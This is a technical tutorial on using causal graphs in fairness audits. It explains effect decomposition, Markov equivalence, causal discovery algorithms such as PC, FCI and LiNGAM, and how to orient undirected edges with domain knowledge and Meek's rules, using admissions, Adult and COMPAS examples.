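# Causal graphs for fairness auditing: orienting edges with domain knowledge and checking the model's fit

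## What is a causal graph, and what does a fairness audit use it for?

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Epidemiologists and social scientists use these graphs to work out which causal claims a dataset can support when they can't run an experiment, and over the past decade machine learning researchers have started using them in fairness audits. A fairness audit examines decisions, or records of how people have fared, for differences between groups such as women and men. The attribute that separates the groups is called the sensitive attribute. With a causal graph, the auditor can investigate how a difference arises as well as how large it is.

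A standard example is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of its male applicants and 34% of its female applicants. But within each department the rates were about the same, as Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) recount in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Both comparisons are valid, but which one is relevant to discrimination against women depends on how sex, department and admission affect one another. A causal graph is a way to write down these relationships.

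Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, describe two invented admissions processes, each with a 14-point gap in favour of men. In the first, the university ignores sex and admits 10% of arts applicants and 80% of science applicants, but 70% of men and only 50% of women apply to the sciences. In the second, department makes no difference, and being male raises an applicant's chance of admission from 10% to 24%. A court that knows only the size of the gap cannot tell which process produced it. A table of admissions by department would distinguish these two, but in harder cases two causal explanations imply the same table.

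### Nodes, arrows and paths

Suppose a graph has three nodes, sex, occupation and income, and the analyst draws three arrows between them: sex → occupation, occupation → income and sex → income. Sex is a parent of the other two, and they are its descendants. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrowheads point. Two paths connect sex to income, one direct and one through occupation. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting node, which is why the graph is usually called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

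Plečko and Bareinboim read an arrow as a possible influence, which may turn out to be zero. Leaving an arrow out makes the stronger claim that there is no direct influence. An analyst who leaves out sex → income asserts that sex can affect income only through occupation, and so rules out direct discrimination before looking at the data.

A variable's role depends on the direction of the arrows connected to it. In sex → occupation → income, occupation is a mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome. Reversing the first arrow gives sex ← occupation → income and makes occupation a confounder, a common cause of the other two. An arrow into sex is absurd here, but an arrow into other attributes can be plausible. Binkyte and colleagues give the example of a hiring system suspected of political bias, where a candidate's social and economic status affects both their politics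 and the schooling that gets them the job. On the path sex → income ← occupation, income is a collider because two arrows meet there.

These roles determine what happens when an analyst holds a variable constant. Bulbulia (2024) explains the rules in the tutorial *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*. Holding a mediator or a confounder constant blocks the path through it. If no other path is open, the variables at the two ends are conditionally independent, which means that neither provides any information about the other once the third is known.

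A path through a collider, by contrast, is closed until we hold the collider constant. Suppose sex and occupation were unrelated, with half of each sex in each of two occupations. Suppose also that 10% of women in the worse-paid occupation and 50% in the better-paid one had high incomes, compared with 30% and 70% of men. Among high earners, 83% of the women but only 70% of the men would then work in the better-paid occupation. Income is the collider here, and looking only at high earners creates an association between sex and occupation that does not exist in the workforce as a whole.

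### Total, direct and indirect effects

Write A for the sensitive attribute (1 or 0), C for occupation and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for success. The raw gap is P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0). The total effect replaces observing A with setting it:

TE = P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(A=0))

Here do(A=1) means an intervention that sets A to 1 for everyone and lets the rest of the process run as before. The raw gap minus the total effect is the spurious part, which comes from confounders.

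Part of the total effect may run through mediators. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, took the idea of a direct effect from a US court ruling of 1996. The court had asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". In symbols, let Y(a, C(b)) be the outcome for a person with attribute a and the occupation that he or she would have had with attribute b. Then the direct and indirect effects are

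DE = P(Y(1, C(0)) = 1) − P(Y(0, C(0)) = 1)

IE = P(Y(0, C(1)) = 1) − P(Y(0, C(0)) = 1)

The first changes the attribute and leaves occupation as it would have been under A = 0. The second leaves the attribute alone and changes only occupation. When nothing confounds the three variables, both follow from ordinary frequencies:

DE = Σ_c [P(Y=1 | A=1, c) − P(Y=1 | A=0, c)] × P(c | A=0)

IE = Σ_c P(Y=1 | A=0, c) × [P(c | A=1) − P(c | A=0)]

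The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not in general. Suppose all the men and none of the women work in one occupation, and only men in that occupation get a bonus. Men in women's jobs would get no bonus, so the direct effect is zero. Women in men's jobs would get none either, so the indirect effect is also zero, yet the total effect is the whole bonus. Pearl's exact rule subtracts the indirect effect of the reverse change from the direct effect: TE(0→1) = DE(0→1) − IE(1→0).

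An average can also hide opposite effects in different groups. Plečko and Bareinboim construct a hiring process in which younger women are 20 percentage points less likely to get the job than younger men, and older men are 20 points less likely than older women. If there are equal numbers of young and old applicants, these effects cancel and the average direct effect of gender is zero.

Auditors separate direct from indirect effects largely for legal reasons. In US law, disparate treatment concerns the direct path, while disparate impact concerns rules that look neutral but harm one group more, and an employer may defend such a rule as a business necessity. Whether an indirect effect counts as discrimination therefore depends on the mediator. Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, call a mediator "explaining" if it justifies a difference, as they think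 education does, and "redlining" if it works as a proxy for the attribute. Choosing between these labels is a judgement about norms that can't be made from the graph alone.

Critics have long objected that it makes no sense to talk about the effects of something nobody can manipulate, such as a person's sex. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that the manipulation is well defined in the model, even though nobody proposes to carry it out. Binkyte and colleagues describe a more practical reading, in which the employer's perception of the person's sex changes, as when researchers send out matching CVs under different names. This reading works well for a hiring decision but poorly for income, because much of the effect of sex on income arises long before any employer sees a CV.

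### Why the direction of an arrow matters

Consider two groups and two occupations, c1 and c0, with these figures:

| | Share in c1 | Share in c0 | Success rate in c1 | Success rate in c0 | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 52% |
| Group 0 | 20% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 28% |

The raw gap is 24 points. Suppose first that occupation is a mediator, A → C → Y. Nothing confounds A, so setting it is equivalent to observing it, and the total effect equals the raw gap. All of this effect is indirect: 60 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 20 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 36 − 12 = 24. The direct effect is zero because the groups succeed equally often within each occupation.

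Now turn one arrow round, so that A ← C → Y. Occupation is a confounder, and the analyst has to adjust for it. That means comparing the groups within each occupation and averaging the differences, with each occupation's share of the whole population as its weight:

TE = Σ_c [P(Y=1 | A=1, c) − P(Y=1 | A=0, c)] × P(c)

Both differences are zero, so the total effect is zero whatever the weights, and all 24 points are spurious. (Binkytė and colleagues, who discuss the same pair of graphs, also use the weights P(c) for the direct effect, where Pearl has P(c | A=0). The choice makes no difference when the gap between the groups is the same in every occupation, as it is here.)

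So one auditor reports a 24-point effect and another reports none, from the same table. A larger sample would not resolve the disagreement, because the two graphs imply the same conditional independence and therefore belong to the same equivalence class.

Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model is a template that sorts all variables into four groups: the sensitive attribute, confounders, mediators and the outcome. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. With this template, the analyst doesn't have to draw the arrows inside each group, but somebody still has to decide which group each variable belongs in, even when software runs the analysis. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents one such software tool. In its analysis of US census data, it treats family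 relationship as a confounder of sex and income, which leaves a total effect of half a point out of a 17.4-point gap. That choice is hard to defend, because values of the variable such as "husband" and "wife" depend on sex.

### What links the graph to the data

A graph is about causes, and a dataset holds only frequencies. Four assumptions connect them.

The causal Markov condition lets an analyst derive predictions about data from a graph. Under this condition, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. For example, if the graph is sex → occupation → income, with no arrow directly from sex to income, then income must be independent of sex within each occupation.

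Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and none from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose being male raised the chance of a high income by five points directly and lowered it by five points through occupation. Sex and income would look unrelated, and an algorithm that relies on faithfulness would leave out the arrow between them. Bulbulia notes that data cannot test this assumption directly. Such cancellation is more plausible in fairness work than it may sound, because a policy to close a gap aims to produce it.

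The third assumption is that there are no unmeasured common causes, meaning that nothing outside the dataset affects two of the variables in it. Binkyte and colleagues think this is fairly safe to assume for sex, which is unlikely to have an earlier cause. But the assumption can fail for later variables, such as profession. They point out that a woman who applies to a technical profession, against social expectations, is probably more motivated than the average man who does. If the dataset has no measure of motivation, a comparison of women and men within the profession can't adjust for that difference.

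Last, there must be no selection, meaning that the process that decides who appears in the dataset must not create associations of its own. In another hiring example from Binkyte and colleagues, the data come mainly from labour union records. Liberals and people who get hired both join unions more often, so union activism is a collider. Using those records already holds union activism constant.

### Adult and COMPAS

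Two datasets recur throughout this literature. The first, *Adult* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1996), has 48,842 records and 14 features, and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), its records come from the Current Population Survey of March 1994, though it is usually described as "1994 census data". It includes only people over 16 who worked more than zero hours a week, which is a selection step if sex affects who does paid work. *Retiring Adult* (2021) places the $50,000 threshold at the 76th percentile of incomes at the time, and at the 89th for women. A gap between the sexes in Adult therefore concerns access to fairly high incomes, and may differ a good deal from the gap in typical pay.

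COMPAS is a risk score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people whom police had arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked how many faced new criminal charges over the next two years. The two-year file has 7,214 rows, one per defendant, according to the case study *Predicting Crime*. "Reoffending" here means a new charge, which depends on policing as well as on conduct. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error in this file, so rates computed from it call for some caution. Audits of COMPAS also differ in the outcome they study. Binkytė and colleagues use reoffending, while Plečko and Bareinboim use the risk score.

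Nobody knows the true causal graph for either dataset. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) treats this as a key challenge for the field, because without a verified graph it is hard to tell whether a path an algorithm finds is a real mechanism of bias or an artefact of the method.

The auditor therefore has to build the graph, usually in three steps. First, an algorithm learns a graph from the data, typically leaving some edges undirected. Second, the auditor orients those edges using knowledge from outside the dataset. Binkyte and colleagues suggest bringing in experts at this step, though *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the experts may not agree. Third, the auditor checks how well the finished graph fits the data. Only after this check does the auditor identify the paths from the sensitive attribute to the outcome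 and compute the effect along each, as *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) does with heart-failure records, comparing several learning algorithms.

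## Why does the data leave some edges without a direction?

Different causal graphs can produce exactly the same frequencies, so two auditors can disagree over the same table. An algorithm that works only from frequencies cannot choose between these graphs, and it leaves an edge undirected wherever the graphs give it different directions.

### Three graphs that fit one table

Take the table of two groups and occupations c1 and c0 again, and suppose the groups are equally large. Each graph is a recipe for generating people one variable at a time, and three different recipes give the same share of people who belong to group 1, work in c1 and succeed:

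A → C → Y: P(A=1) × P(c1 | A=1) × P(Y=1 | c1) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24

A ← C → Y: P(c1) × P(A=1 | c1) × P(Y=1 | c1) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24

A ← C ← Y: P(Y=1) × P(c1 | Y=1) × P(A=1 | c1) = 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.24

The other seven combinations match too. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives the general reason, Bayes' rule. Because P(a) × P(c | a) equals P(c) × P(a | c), the probabilities needed for one recipe always determine those needed for the others.

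All three graphs imply that A and Y are independent given C, and they imply no other conditional independence. In the collider A → C ← Y, A and Y are independent until we hold C constant. The table rules out the collider, because 52% of group 1 succeed overall but only 28% of group 0 do. The data can't distinguish between the other three graphs.

### What equivalent graphs have in common

Verma and Pearl's theorem extends this to graphs of any size. Two graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same conditional independences, if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the graph without its arrowheads, and a v-structure is a collider whose two causes are not joined to each other. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) also credits Frydenberg with the result.

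The proof first shows that independences determine the skeleton. If no arrow joins two variables, holding the parents of both constant makes them independent. If an arrow joins them, no choice of variables to hold constant makes them independent. Independences also determine the v-structures. When two unjoined variables have a common neighbour C, the sets that make them independent all exclude C if it is a collider and all include it otherwise.

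The usual starting graph for an audit has sex → occupation → income and also sex → income. All three pairs are joined, so there can be no v-structure, which requires two causes with no edge between them. All six ways of directing the edges without a cycle are therefore equivalent, and data on only these three variables can't determine the direction of any edge.

A completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG, summarises an equivalence class in one drawing. It has the skeleton that all members share, with an arrow where an edge has the same direction in every member and a plain line where the direction varies. For the table above, the CPDAG is A − C − Y. Three of the four ways to direct its two edges stay in the class. The fourth, A → C ← Y, makes C a collider and belongs to another class. Directing one edge may therefore leave fewer choices for the next.

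### The PC algorithm, step by step

The best-known way to learn a CPDAG is the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced in 1991. PC stands for Peter and Clark. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes the algorithm's steps, which run as follows on the three variables.

1. Join every pair: A − C, C − Y and A − Y.
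2. Test each pair with nothing held constant. The groups differ in occupation (80% against 20% in c1), the occupations differ in success (60% against 20%), and the groups differ in success (52% against 28%). All three edges stay.
3. Test each pair with one other variable held constant. Within each occupation the groups succeed equally often, so PC removes A − Y and records C as the variable that separated the pair. The other edges survive. Among successful people, for instance, 92% of group 1 but only 43% of group 0 work in c1.
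4. Look for v-structures. A and Y are unjoined and share the neighbour C. PC would draw A → C ← Y if C were missing from the recorded separating set, but C is in it, so PC draws no arrow.
5. Spread any arrows to neighbouring edges. There are none to spread, and the output is A − C − Y.

For categorical data, the tests compare the counts in the table with the counts expected under independence. If there are 1,000 people, 500 work in c1. Of those 500, 400 belong to group 1 and 300 succeed. If group and success are independent within c1, the expected number of successful members of group 1 is 400 × 300 / 500 = 240, which is exactly the number in the table. Real samples rarely match exactly, so PC removes an edge unless the mismatch is so large that chance would produce one at least that large in fewer than, say, 1% or 5% of samples.

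Adding a variable can direct the edges. Suppose the dataset also records the region R where each person grew up, which is unrelated to group and affects success only by affecting occupation. PC finds A and R independent with nothing held constant, so C is not in their separating set, and step 4 draws A → C ← R. Step 5 then directs C → Y, because the opposite arrow would make a second v-structure, A → C ← Y, which step 4 has already ruled out. (The same rules spread the directions that an analyst supplies from domain knowledge.) So data alone can sometimes establish that sex affects occupation, if they include another cause of occupation that is unrelated to sex.

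### What GES and FCI return

Greedy equivalence search (GES) replaces the tests with a score such as BIC, which rewards fit and penalizes complexity. It starts with no edges, adds whichever edge improves the score most until no addition helps, and then removes edges in the same way. It searches over equivalence classes rather than single graphs because BIC gives every graph in a class the same score. Like PC, it returns a CPDAG.

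Fast causal inference (FCI) does not assume that the dataset contains every common cause, and it allows for selection. It returns a partial ancestral graph, in which each end of an edge has an arrowhead, a tail or a circle. A circle means that the end is undetermined. For the table of groups and occupations, all four ends are circles. The edge between A and C could mean that A causes C, that C causes A, that something unmeasured causes both, or some combination of these.

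FCI is also more cautious when region is in the data. It puts arrowheads at occupation on the edges from group and region but leaves circles at the other ends. This means that occupation does not cause group, but group may either affect occupation or merely share an unmeasured cause with it. The arrow from occupation to success still holds, because if an unmeasured common cause alone linked those two, group and success would be unrelated overall.

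### An experiment with a known graph

Binkytė and colleagues tested these algorithms on simulated data, where the true graph is known. They generated 100,000 samples of six continuous variables joined by seven arrows. Each variable was a weighted sum of its parents plus Gaussian (normally distributed) noise. PC, FCI and GES all found the same structure, directing four edges correctly and leaving three undirected.

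Reversing some of the arrows and adjusting the weights and amounts of noise can produce exactly the same joint distribution, so a larger sample would not have helped. Binkytė and colleagues conclude that only background knowledge can direct the three edges. For instance, knowing that X1 comes before X2 directs X1 → X2, and X2 → X3 follows. But in their own experiment, a fourth algorithm directed every edge once they changed the shape of the noise.

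That algorithm, LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), looks for an asymmetry that independence tests between the variables don't detect. Suppose X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y = X + E, where E is noise with the same even spread. If we predict Y from X, the error is E, which ranges from −1 to 1 whatever the value of X. If we predict X from Y, the best straight line is X = Y/2 and the error is (X − E)/2. When Y is 2, its maximum, X and E must both be 1, so the error is zero. When Y is 0, the error can be anything from −1 to 1. The error is uncorrelated with Y, but its spread depends on Y, so this direction is wrong.

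With Gaussian noise the asymmetry disappears, because the errors are independent of the predictor in both directions. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, shows that this happens only if both sources of noise are Gaussian, and adds that nearly Gaussian noise gives little information about direction in a finite sample.

The experiment confirmed this. On the Gaussian data, LiNGAM failed to recover the graph but still returned a complete set of arrows, and nothing in the output marked them as unreliable. When Binkytė and colleagues switched to evenly spread noise, it recovered the whole graph. That success depended on the threshold below which LiNGAM discards effects. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.03 added a false edge, and someone who didn't know the true graph would have had trouble telling which threshold was right.

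Other assumptions can direct edges. Ni explains that if every variable has the same amount of noise, the graph can be identified even from Gaussian data, because a variable with no causes has the smallest variance. The noise in this experiment had standard deviations from 0.2 to 1.3, so the assumption was false. Whether the assumption holds also depends on units, because measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars changes its variance but not its causes.

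### Why these methods seldom help with sex

Binkytė and colleagues did not run LiNGAM on Adult or COMPAS, because both datasets mix categorical and numerical variables. LiNGAM assumes that every variable with a cause is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise. A two-valued attribute such as sex could in principle appear in the model as a variable with no causes and a numerical effect, such as hours worked. But marital status can't be a weighted sum plus noise, and neither can an outcome such as "earns more than $50,000". Figueiredo and Oliveira (2023) point out in *Distinguishing Cause from Effect on Categorical Data* that addition isn't defined for unordered categories, so noise can't be added to them.

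Without some such restriction, both directions fit any table of two categorical variables perfectly. If the edge runs from sex to income, the table can be generated by drawing each person's sex in the right proportions and then drawing income at the rate for that sex. If it runs from income to sex, income is drawn first, and then sex at the rate for that income. When both variables have two values, the table contains three free proportions, and each direction uses three numbers to match them, one for the first variable and two for the rates of the second.

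Researchers have looked for restrictions that break this tie. *Bivariate Causal Discovery for Categorical Data via Classification with Optimal Label Permutation* (Ni, 2022) fits a simplified model in each direction and picks the direction with the better likelihood. With five categories on each side, a full table has 24 free proportions and the simplified model has 15 parameters, so it can fit the data in one direction but not the other. The method requires more than two categories because with two there is nothing to simplify. *Ordinal Causal Discovery* (2022) instead uses the order of categories, which could help with education levels but not with sex.

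Figueiredo and Oliveira's own method accepts two-valued variables. It favors the direction in which every category of the cause gives the same set of probabilities for the effect, possibly in a different order. Groups with success rates of 52% and 28% don't satisfy this, since 52 and 48 are not 28 and 72 rearranged. The reverse direction doesn't satisfy it either, since 65% of successful people and 40% of unsuccessful people belong to group 1. Given enough data, the method would return "undecided".

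On 112 benchmark pairs of categorical variables, the method was correct 61% of the time and two competing methods were correct 41% and 47% of the time, with "undecided" counted as wrong. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. For occupation and income in Adult, the method returned "undecided", while both competitors returned occupation → income. These methods also assume that no unmeasured cause affects both variables. Their results are weak support for a legal or policy finding, particularly when nobody seriously doubts the direction of an edge between sex and income.

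### Undirected edges and wrong arrows

An undirected edge in a correct CPDAG means that the independences in the population allow both directions, so no amount of further data of the same kind would orient it. A wrong arrow usually comes from a mistaken independence test. PC is prone to such mistakes because it treats a failure to detect an association as proof that there is none.

Suppose the audit has only 100 people, 50 from each group. A test at the 5% level would miss the 24-point gap in success about three times in ten. In those cases, PC would remove A − Y at step 2 with nothing held constant. If the other two edges remained, PC would draw A → C ← Y at step 4 because C is not in the separating set. In that graph, success affects occupation, and group does not affect success, directly or indirectly. An auditor relying on it would report a total effect of zero, although the total effect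 in the graph that generated the data is 24 points.

Larger samples fix this for strong effects, but weak chains remain a problem. In *How PC-based Methods Err*, Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025) simulate X → Y → Z with both effects set to 0.2, so X's effect on Z is only 0.04. They report that X and Z test as independent in most simulations even with 10,000 samples. That looks too pessimistic for a standard correlation test, which should detect a link this size about 97% of the time at the 5% level. With 1,000 samples, however, the test would miss the link about three times in four, and PC would then draw the false collider.

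Faltenbacher and colleagues also propose comparing the finished graph with the result of every test PC ran, which requires no extra tests. A mismatch means there is an error somewhere. But the false collider passes this check, because after PC removes the edge between X and Z, it never tests them with Y held constant.

Conservative PC, a modified version of the algorithm, does run that test. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2012; first appeared in 2006) describes how it checks all the relevant separating sets before drawing a v-structure. If some contain the middle variable and others don't, it marks the triple as ambiguous. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 cases and up to 100 variables, it drew far fewer false arrowheads than PC and missed almost the same number of true ones, but it marked roughly 30% to 40% of the unjoined pairs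 with a common neighbour as ambiguous. That is usually a good trade for an audit, because an undirected edge leaves the effect open, while a false arrow produces a definite wrong answer.

Some arrows will be wrong however large the sample. For example, women might more often become nurses and men electricians, with both jobs paying equally well, while managers earn more but are as likely to be women as men. Sex then affects occupation and occupation affects income, yet sex and income are unrelated. This violates faithfulness, so PC would draw sex → occupation ← income.

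Test errors can also leave edges undirected when the data should have determined their direction. In the example with region, a chance association between group and region would keep an edge between them. PC would then miss the v-structure at occupation and leave every edge in the graph undirected. Test errors become harder to avoid as PC holds more variables constant. Five variables with five categories each would divide Adult's 48,842 records into 3,125 cells, with an average of about 16 people per cell. An undirected edge in a real audit may therefore result from either equivalence or a shortage of data, and a larger sample would help only in the second case.

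## How do analysts orient edges with domain knowledge?

Analysts can use domain knowledge to orient edges that the data can't. If people generally finish their education before starting their present occupation, an analyst can draw education → occupation, even though the opposite arrow may fit the data equally well. Orienting one edge often determines the direction of others, so the analyst needs a procedure that works out everything the knowledge implies and stops if the knowledge contradicts the learned graph.

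### The forms that knowledge takes

An analyst who requires an edge, such as education → occupation, asserts that one variable directly affects another. Forbidding an edge is a weaker claim because it only rules out one direction. Bang and Didelez (2023) point out in *Do we become wiser with time?* that an analyst who knows A comes before B can forbid B → A, but A may still have no effect on B. The ban produces an arrow A → B only if the algorithm has already joined the two variables.

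Listing forbidden edges one by one is tedious, so analysts often sort the variables into tiers. No arrow may run from a later tier to an earlier one. If sex and race are in tier 1, education is in tier 2, and occupation, working hours and income are in tier 3, the ordering forbids 11 arrows, including income → education. It leaves the direction between occupation and income open because they share a tier. Studies that follow people for years already have tiers, one for each round of interviews. Adult comes from a single survey, so the analyst has to work out the order from what the variables mean.

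With an ancestral claim, the analyst asserts that one variable affects another without specifying the route. *On the Representation of Causal Background Knowledge* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chain, smoking − bronchitis − dyspnoea (shortness of breath). Three ways of orienting the edges fit the data, but if doctors know that smoking causes dyspnoea, only smoking → bronchitis → dyspnoea remains.

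An ancestral claim can also have consequences that arrows can't show. Another example from Fang and colleagues can be adapted to an audit by naming its four variables sex, education, occupation and income. Every pair is joined except sex and income, and the class contains ten graphs. The claim that sex affects income leaves four of them. All four have education → income and occupation → income, along with sex → education, sex → occupation or both. No combination of arrows and plain lines can show this "or". A drawing with only the two shared arrows covers six graphs, including two that the claim rules out, in which education and occupation both affect sex.

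Placing sex first avoids this problem. It directs both edges out of sex, which implies the two arrows into income and leaves only education − occupation unoriented.

### Meek's four rules

*Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* (Meek, 2013; first published in 1995) gives four rules for finding which other edges can be directed once an arrow is known. The rules rely on two constraints, that all graphs in an equivalence class have the same v-structures and that no causal graph contains a cycle. In each case below, the graph has an undirected edge X − Y, and the analyst can direct it as X → Y because the opposite arrow would break one of these constraints.

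| Rule | What else the graph contains | What Y → X would create |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W → X, with W and Y not joined | A new v-structure, W → X ← Y |
| 2 | X → W → Y | A cycle, X → W → Y → X |
| 3 | W → Y ← Z, with X joined to W and Z, and W and Z not joined | A new v-structure, W → X ← Z |
| 4 | Z → W → Y, with X joined to W and Z, and Z and Y not joined | A new v-structure, Z → X ← Y |

The first two rules follow directly. For rule 3, suppose Y → X. Since W → Y → X, rule 2 requires W → X to avoid a cycle, and Z → X by the same reasoning. W and Z are not joined, so they form a v-structure at X that no graph in the class has. For rule 4, suppose again that Y → X. Then W → Y → X requires W → X, and Z → W → X requires Z → X, so Z and Y form a new v-structure at X.

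Meek proved that these rules find every direction that required and forbidden edges imply. *Active causal structure learning with advice* (2023) notes that the rules lead to the same final graph whatever order the analyst applies them in.

Rule 4 is needed only when the analyst adds domain knowledge. In a CPDAG, whenever an arrow Z → W meets an undirected edge W − X, the arrow Z → X is also present, so rule 1 directs X → Y without rule 4. Domain knowledge can break this pattern. Bang and Didelez prove that rule 1 is enough when an analyst starts from a CPDAG and adds only tiers.

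This process produces a maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graph, or MPDAG. It has the same skeleton and v-structures as the CPDAG. An edge is directed if it points the same way in every graph consistent with both the data and the domain knowledge, and otherwise it stays undirected.

### Counting the graphs that remain

Take the chain sex − education − occupation − income, where each variable is joined only to its neighbours. There are eight ways to direct three edges, but four of them create a v-structure. The other four make up the class:

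1. sex → education → occupation → income
2. sex ← education → occupation → income
3. sex ← education ← occupation → income
4. sex ← education ← occupation ← income

If the analyst adds only sex → education, rule 1 gives education → occupation, because sex and occupation are not joined. Rule 1 then gives occupation → income, because education and income are not joined, and this leaves only graph 1.

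If the analyst adds education → occupation instead, rule 1 again gives occupation → income, but no rule directs sex − education, so graphs 1 and 2 both remain. In graph 1, the total effect of sex on income equals the raw gap. In graph 2, education is a confounder and the total effect is zero. The added fact is correct and two of the three edges are now directed, but the analyst still can't tell whether sex affects income, which is the audit's main question.

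Now suppose that sex, occupation and income are all joined to one another, which gives the six equivalent graphs from earlier, one for each order of the variables. Putting sex first directs two edges, sex → occupation and sex → income, and leaves two graphs. Rule 1 doesn't apply because every pair is joined. Putting income last as well directs the remaining edge, occupation → income, and leaves one graph.

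Placing sex first in the causal order leaves two possible graphs. Both imply the same total effect of sex on income, since nothing confounds sex in either graph, but they differ in how much of that effect is direct. If the edge is occupation → income, some of the effect may run through occupation. If it is income → occupation, occupation is not a mediator and the whole effect is direct.

If five variables are all joined to one another, 120 directed acyclic graphs are possible, and putting sex first still leaves 24. Rules 1, 3 and 4 all need a pair of variables that are not joined, so in a dense graph the analyst has to supply most of the directions. In a sparse graph, a little knowledge orients more edges. Bang and Didelez give an example with seven edges, only two of which can be oriented from the data. Sorting the variables into three tiers orients four more, two because they cross between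 tiers and two by rule 1.

Reading an MPDAG takes more care than reading a CPDAG. Perković, Kalisch and Maathuis (2017), in *Interpreting and using CPDAGs with background knowledge*, describe a class of ten graphs over four variables. If we label the variables education, occupation, health and marital status to suit an audit, undirected edges join every pair except health and marital status. Adding education → occupation leaves five graphs and directs no other edge. The path occupation − health − education can't run from occupation to education, even though both its edges are undirected, because it would form a cycle with education → occupation. An auditor who lists possible causal paths therefore has to check for arrows between any two variables on a path, including arrows that are not part of it. Bang and Didelez show that this problem never arises when the knowledge consists only of tiers.

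### When the knowledge contradicts the graph

Meek's procedure adds required edges one at a time and applies the rules after each. It fails if the graph already contains the opposite arrow, has no edge between the two variables, or contains an arrow the analyst has forbidden.

Suppose one analyst enters sex → education for the chain above, and a colleague enters income → occupation, perhaps because money helps people train for better jobs. Either claim alone is compatible with the data, but together they would create a v-structure somewhere between sex and income, which the data have already ruled out. The procedure fails when it reaches the second claim because applying rule 1 after the first has already given occupation → income.

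A failure can mean either that one of the analyst's claims is false or that the learned graph is wrong. Bang and Didelez note that statistical errors in learning the CPDAG can also cause contradictions. In the audit of 100 people described earlier, PC could miss the association between group and success and draw group → occupation ← success. An analyst who has forbidden arrows from success to occupation would then get a failure caused by the error in the graph. It makes sense to review the tests behind the disputed arrow before deciding whether to drop the claim or the arrow.

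Passing the check, however, is weak evidence that the knowledge is correct, because it shows only that at least one graph in the class agrees with it. The claim occupation → education would pass for the chain, as would income → occupation if nobody had entered anything about sex. If an edge is undirected in the CPDAG, the first claim about it will pass in either direction, so its accuracy depends entirely on the person who makes it.

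### Before or after the search

Analysts can also give the algorithm their domain knowledge at the start, instead of adding it after the algorithm finishes. If the knowledge is correct and the tests make no errors, a sound method reaches the same MPDAG either way. Real tests do make errors, so the two results can differ, and knowledge supplied at the start can reduce the number of tests.

*Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery* (Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to use domain knowledge in PC. If the analyst knows that two variables are joined, PC can skip every test of that pair. PC can also leave known effects out of the variables it holds constant, because holding the parents of one variable constant is enough to separate an unjoined pair. This saves computing time and avoids some of the tests that hold many variables constant, which are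 the most prone to error.

Knowledge that two variables are *not* joined is harder to use. Schubert and colleagues show that the obvious approach, deleting the edge at the start, can produce false arrows even when the knowledge is correct and every test gives the right answer.

In the earlier table of two groups and two occupations, for example, group affects success only through occupation. Suppose the auditor knows this and deletes the edge between group and success in advance. PC then never tests this pair, so it doesn't record that holding occupation constant separates them. Schubert and colleagues report that two widely used packages, pcalg and causal-learn, treat the missing record as an empty separating set. Because occupation is not in the empty set, PC draws group → occupation ← success. In this graph, the total effect of group on success is zero instead of 24 points, even though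 what the auditor entered was true.

A third package, tetrad, draws no v-structure when the record is missing, which avoids the false collider but also misses real ones. Schubert and colleagues' version of PC postpones the test. It sets the pair aside, finishes the rest of the skeleton, and then searches for variables that separate the pair. If it finds none, it keeps the edge. In their experiments, more knowledge only improved this version's accuracy, but it made the graphs from the existing packages worse in most settings.

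Adding knowledge after the search keeps contradictions between the data and the knowledge visible. If the software overrides a v-structure that conflicts with a tier, the user may never learn that the data supported the opposite direction. An auditor can get the benefits of both approaches by running the search twice, with and without the knowledge, and investigating any arrow that changes direction.

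### Directing an edge and reversing one

When an analyst directs an undirected edge and applies Meek's rules, the graph stays in the same equivalence class. Its skeleton and v-structures don't change, so it implies the same independences. The analyst has therefore added a causal claim without contradicting the data.

Reversing an arrow, by contrast, usually produces a graph from another class, because an arrow in a CPDAG has the same direction in every graph in the class. In the earlier example with region, the data alone gave sex → occupation ← region. Reversing the first arrow gives sex ← occupation ← region, which implies that sex and region are associated, but the test found no association between them. An analyst who makes this change is claiming that the test was wrong or that the dataset breaks one of the assumptions behind it, for example because of selection.

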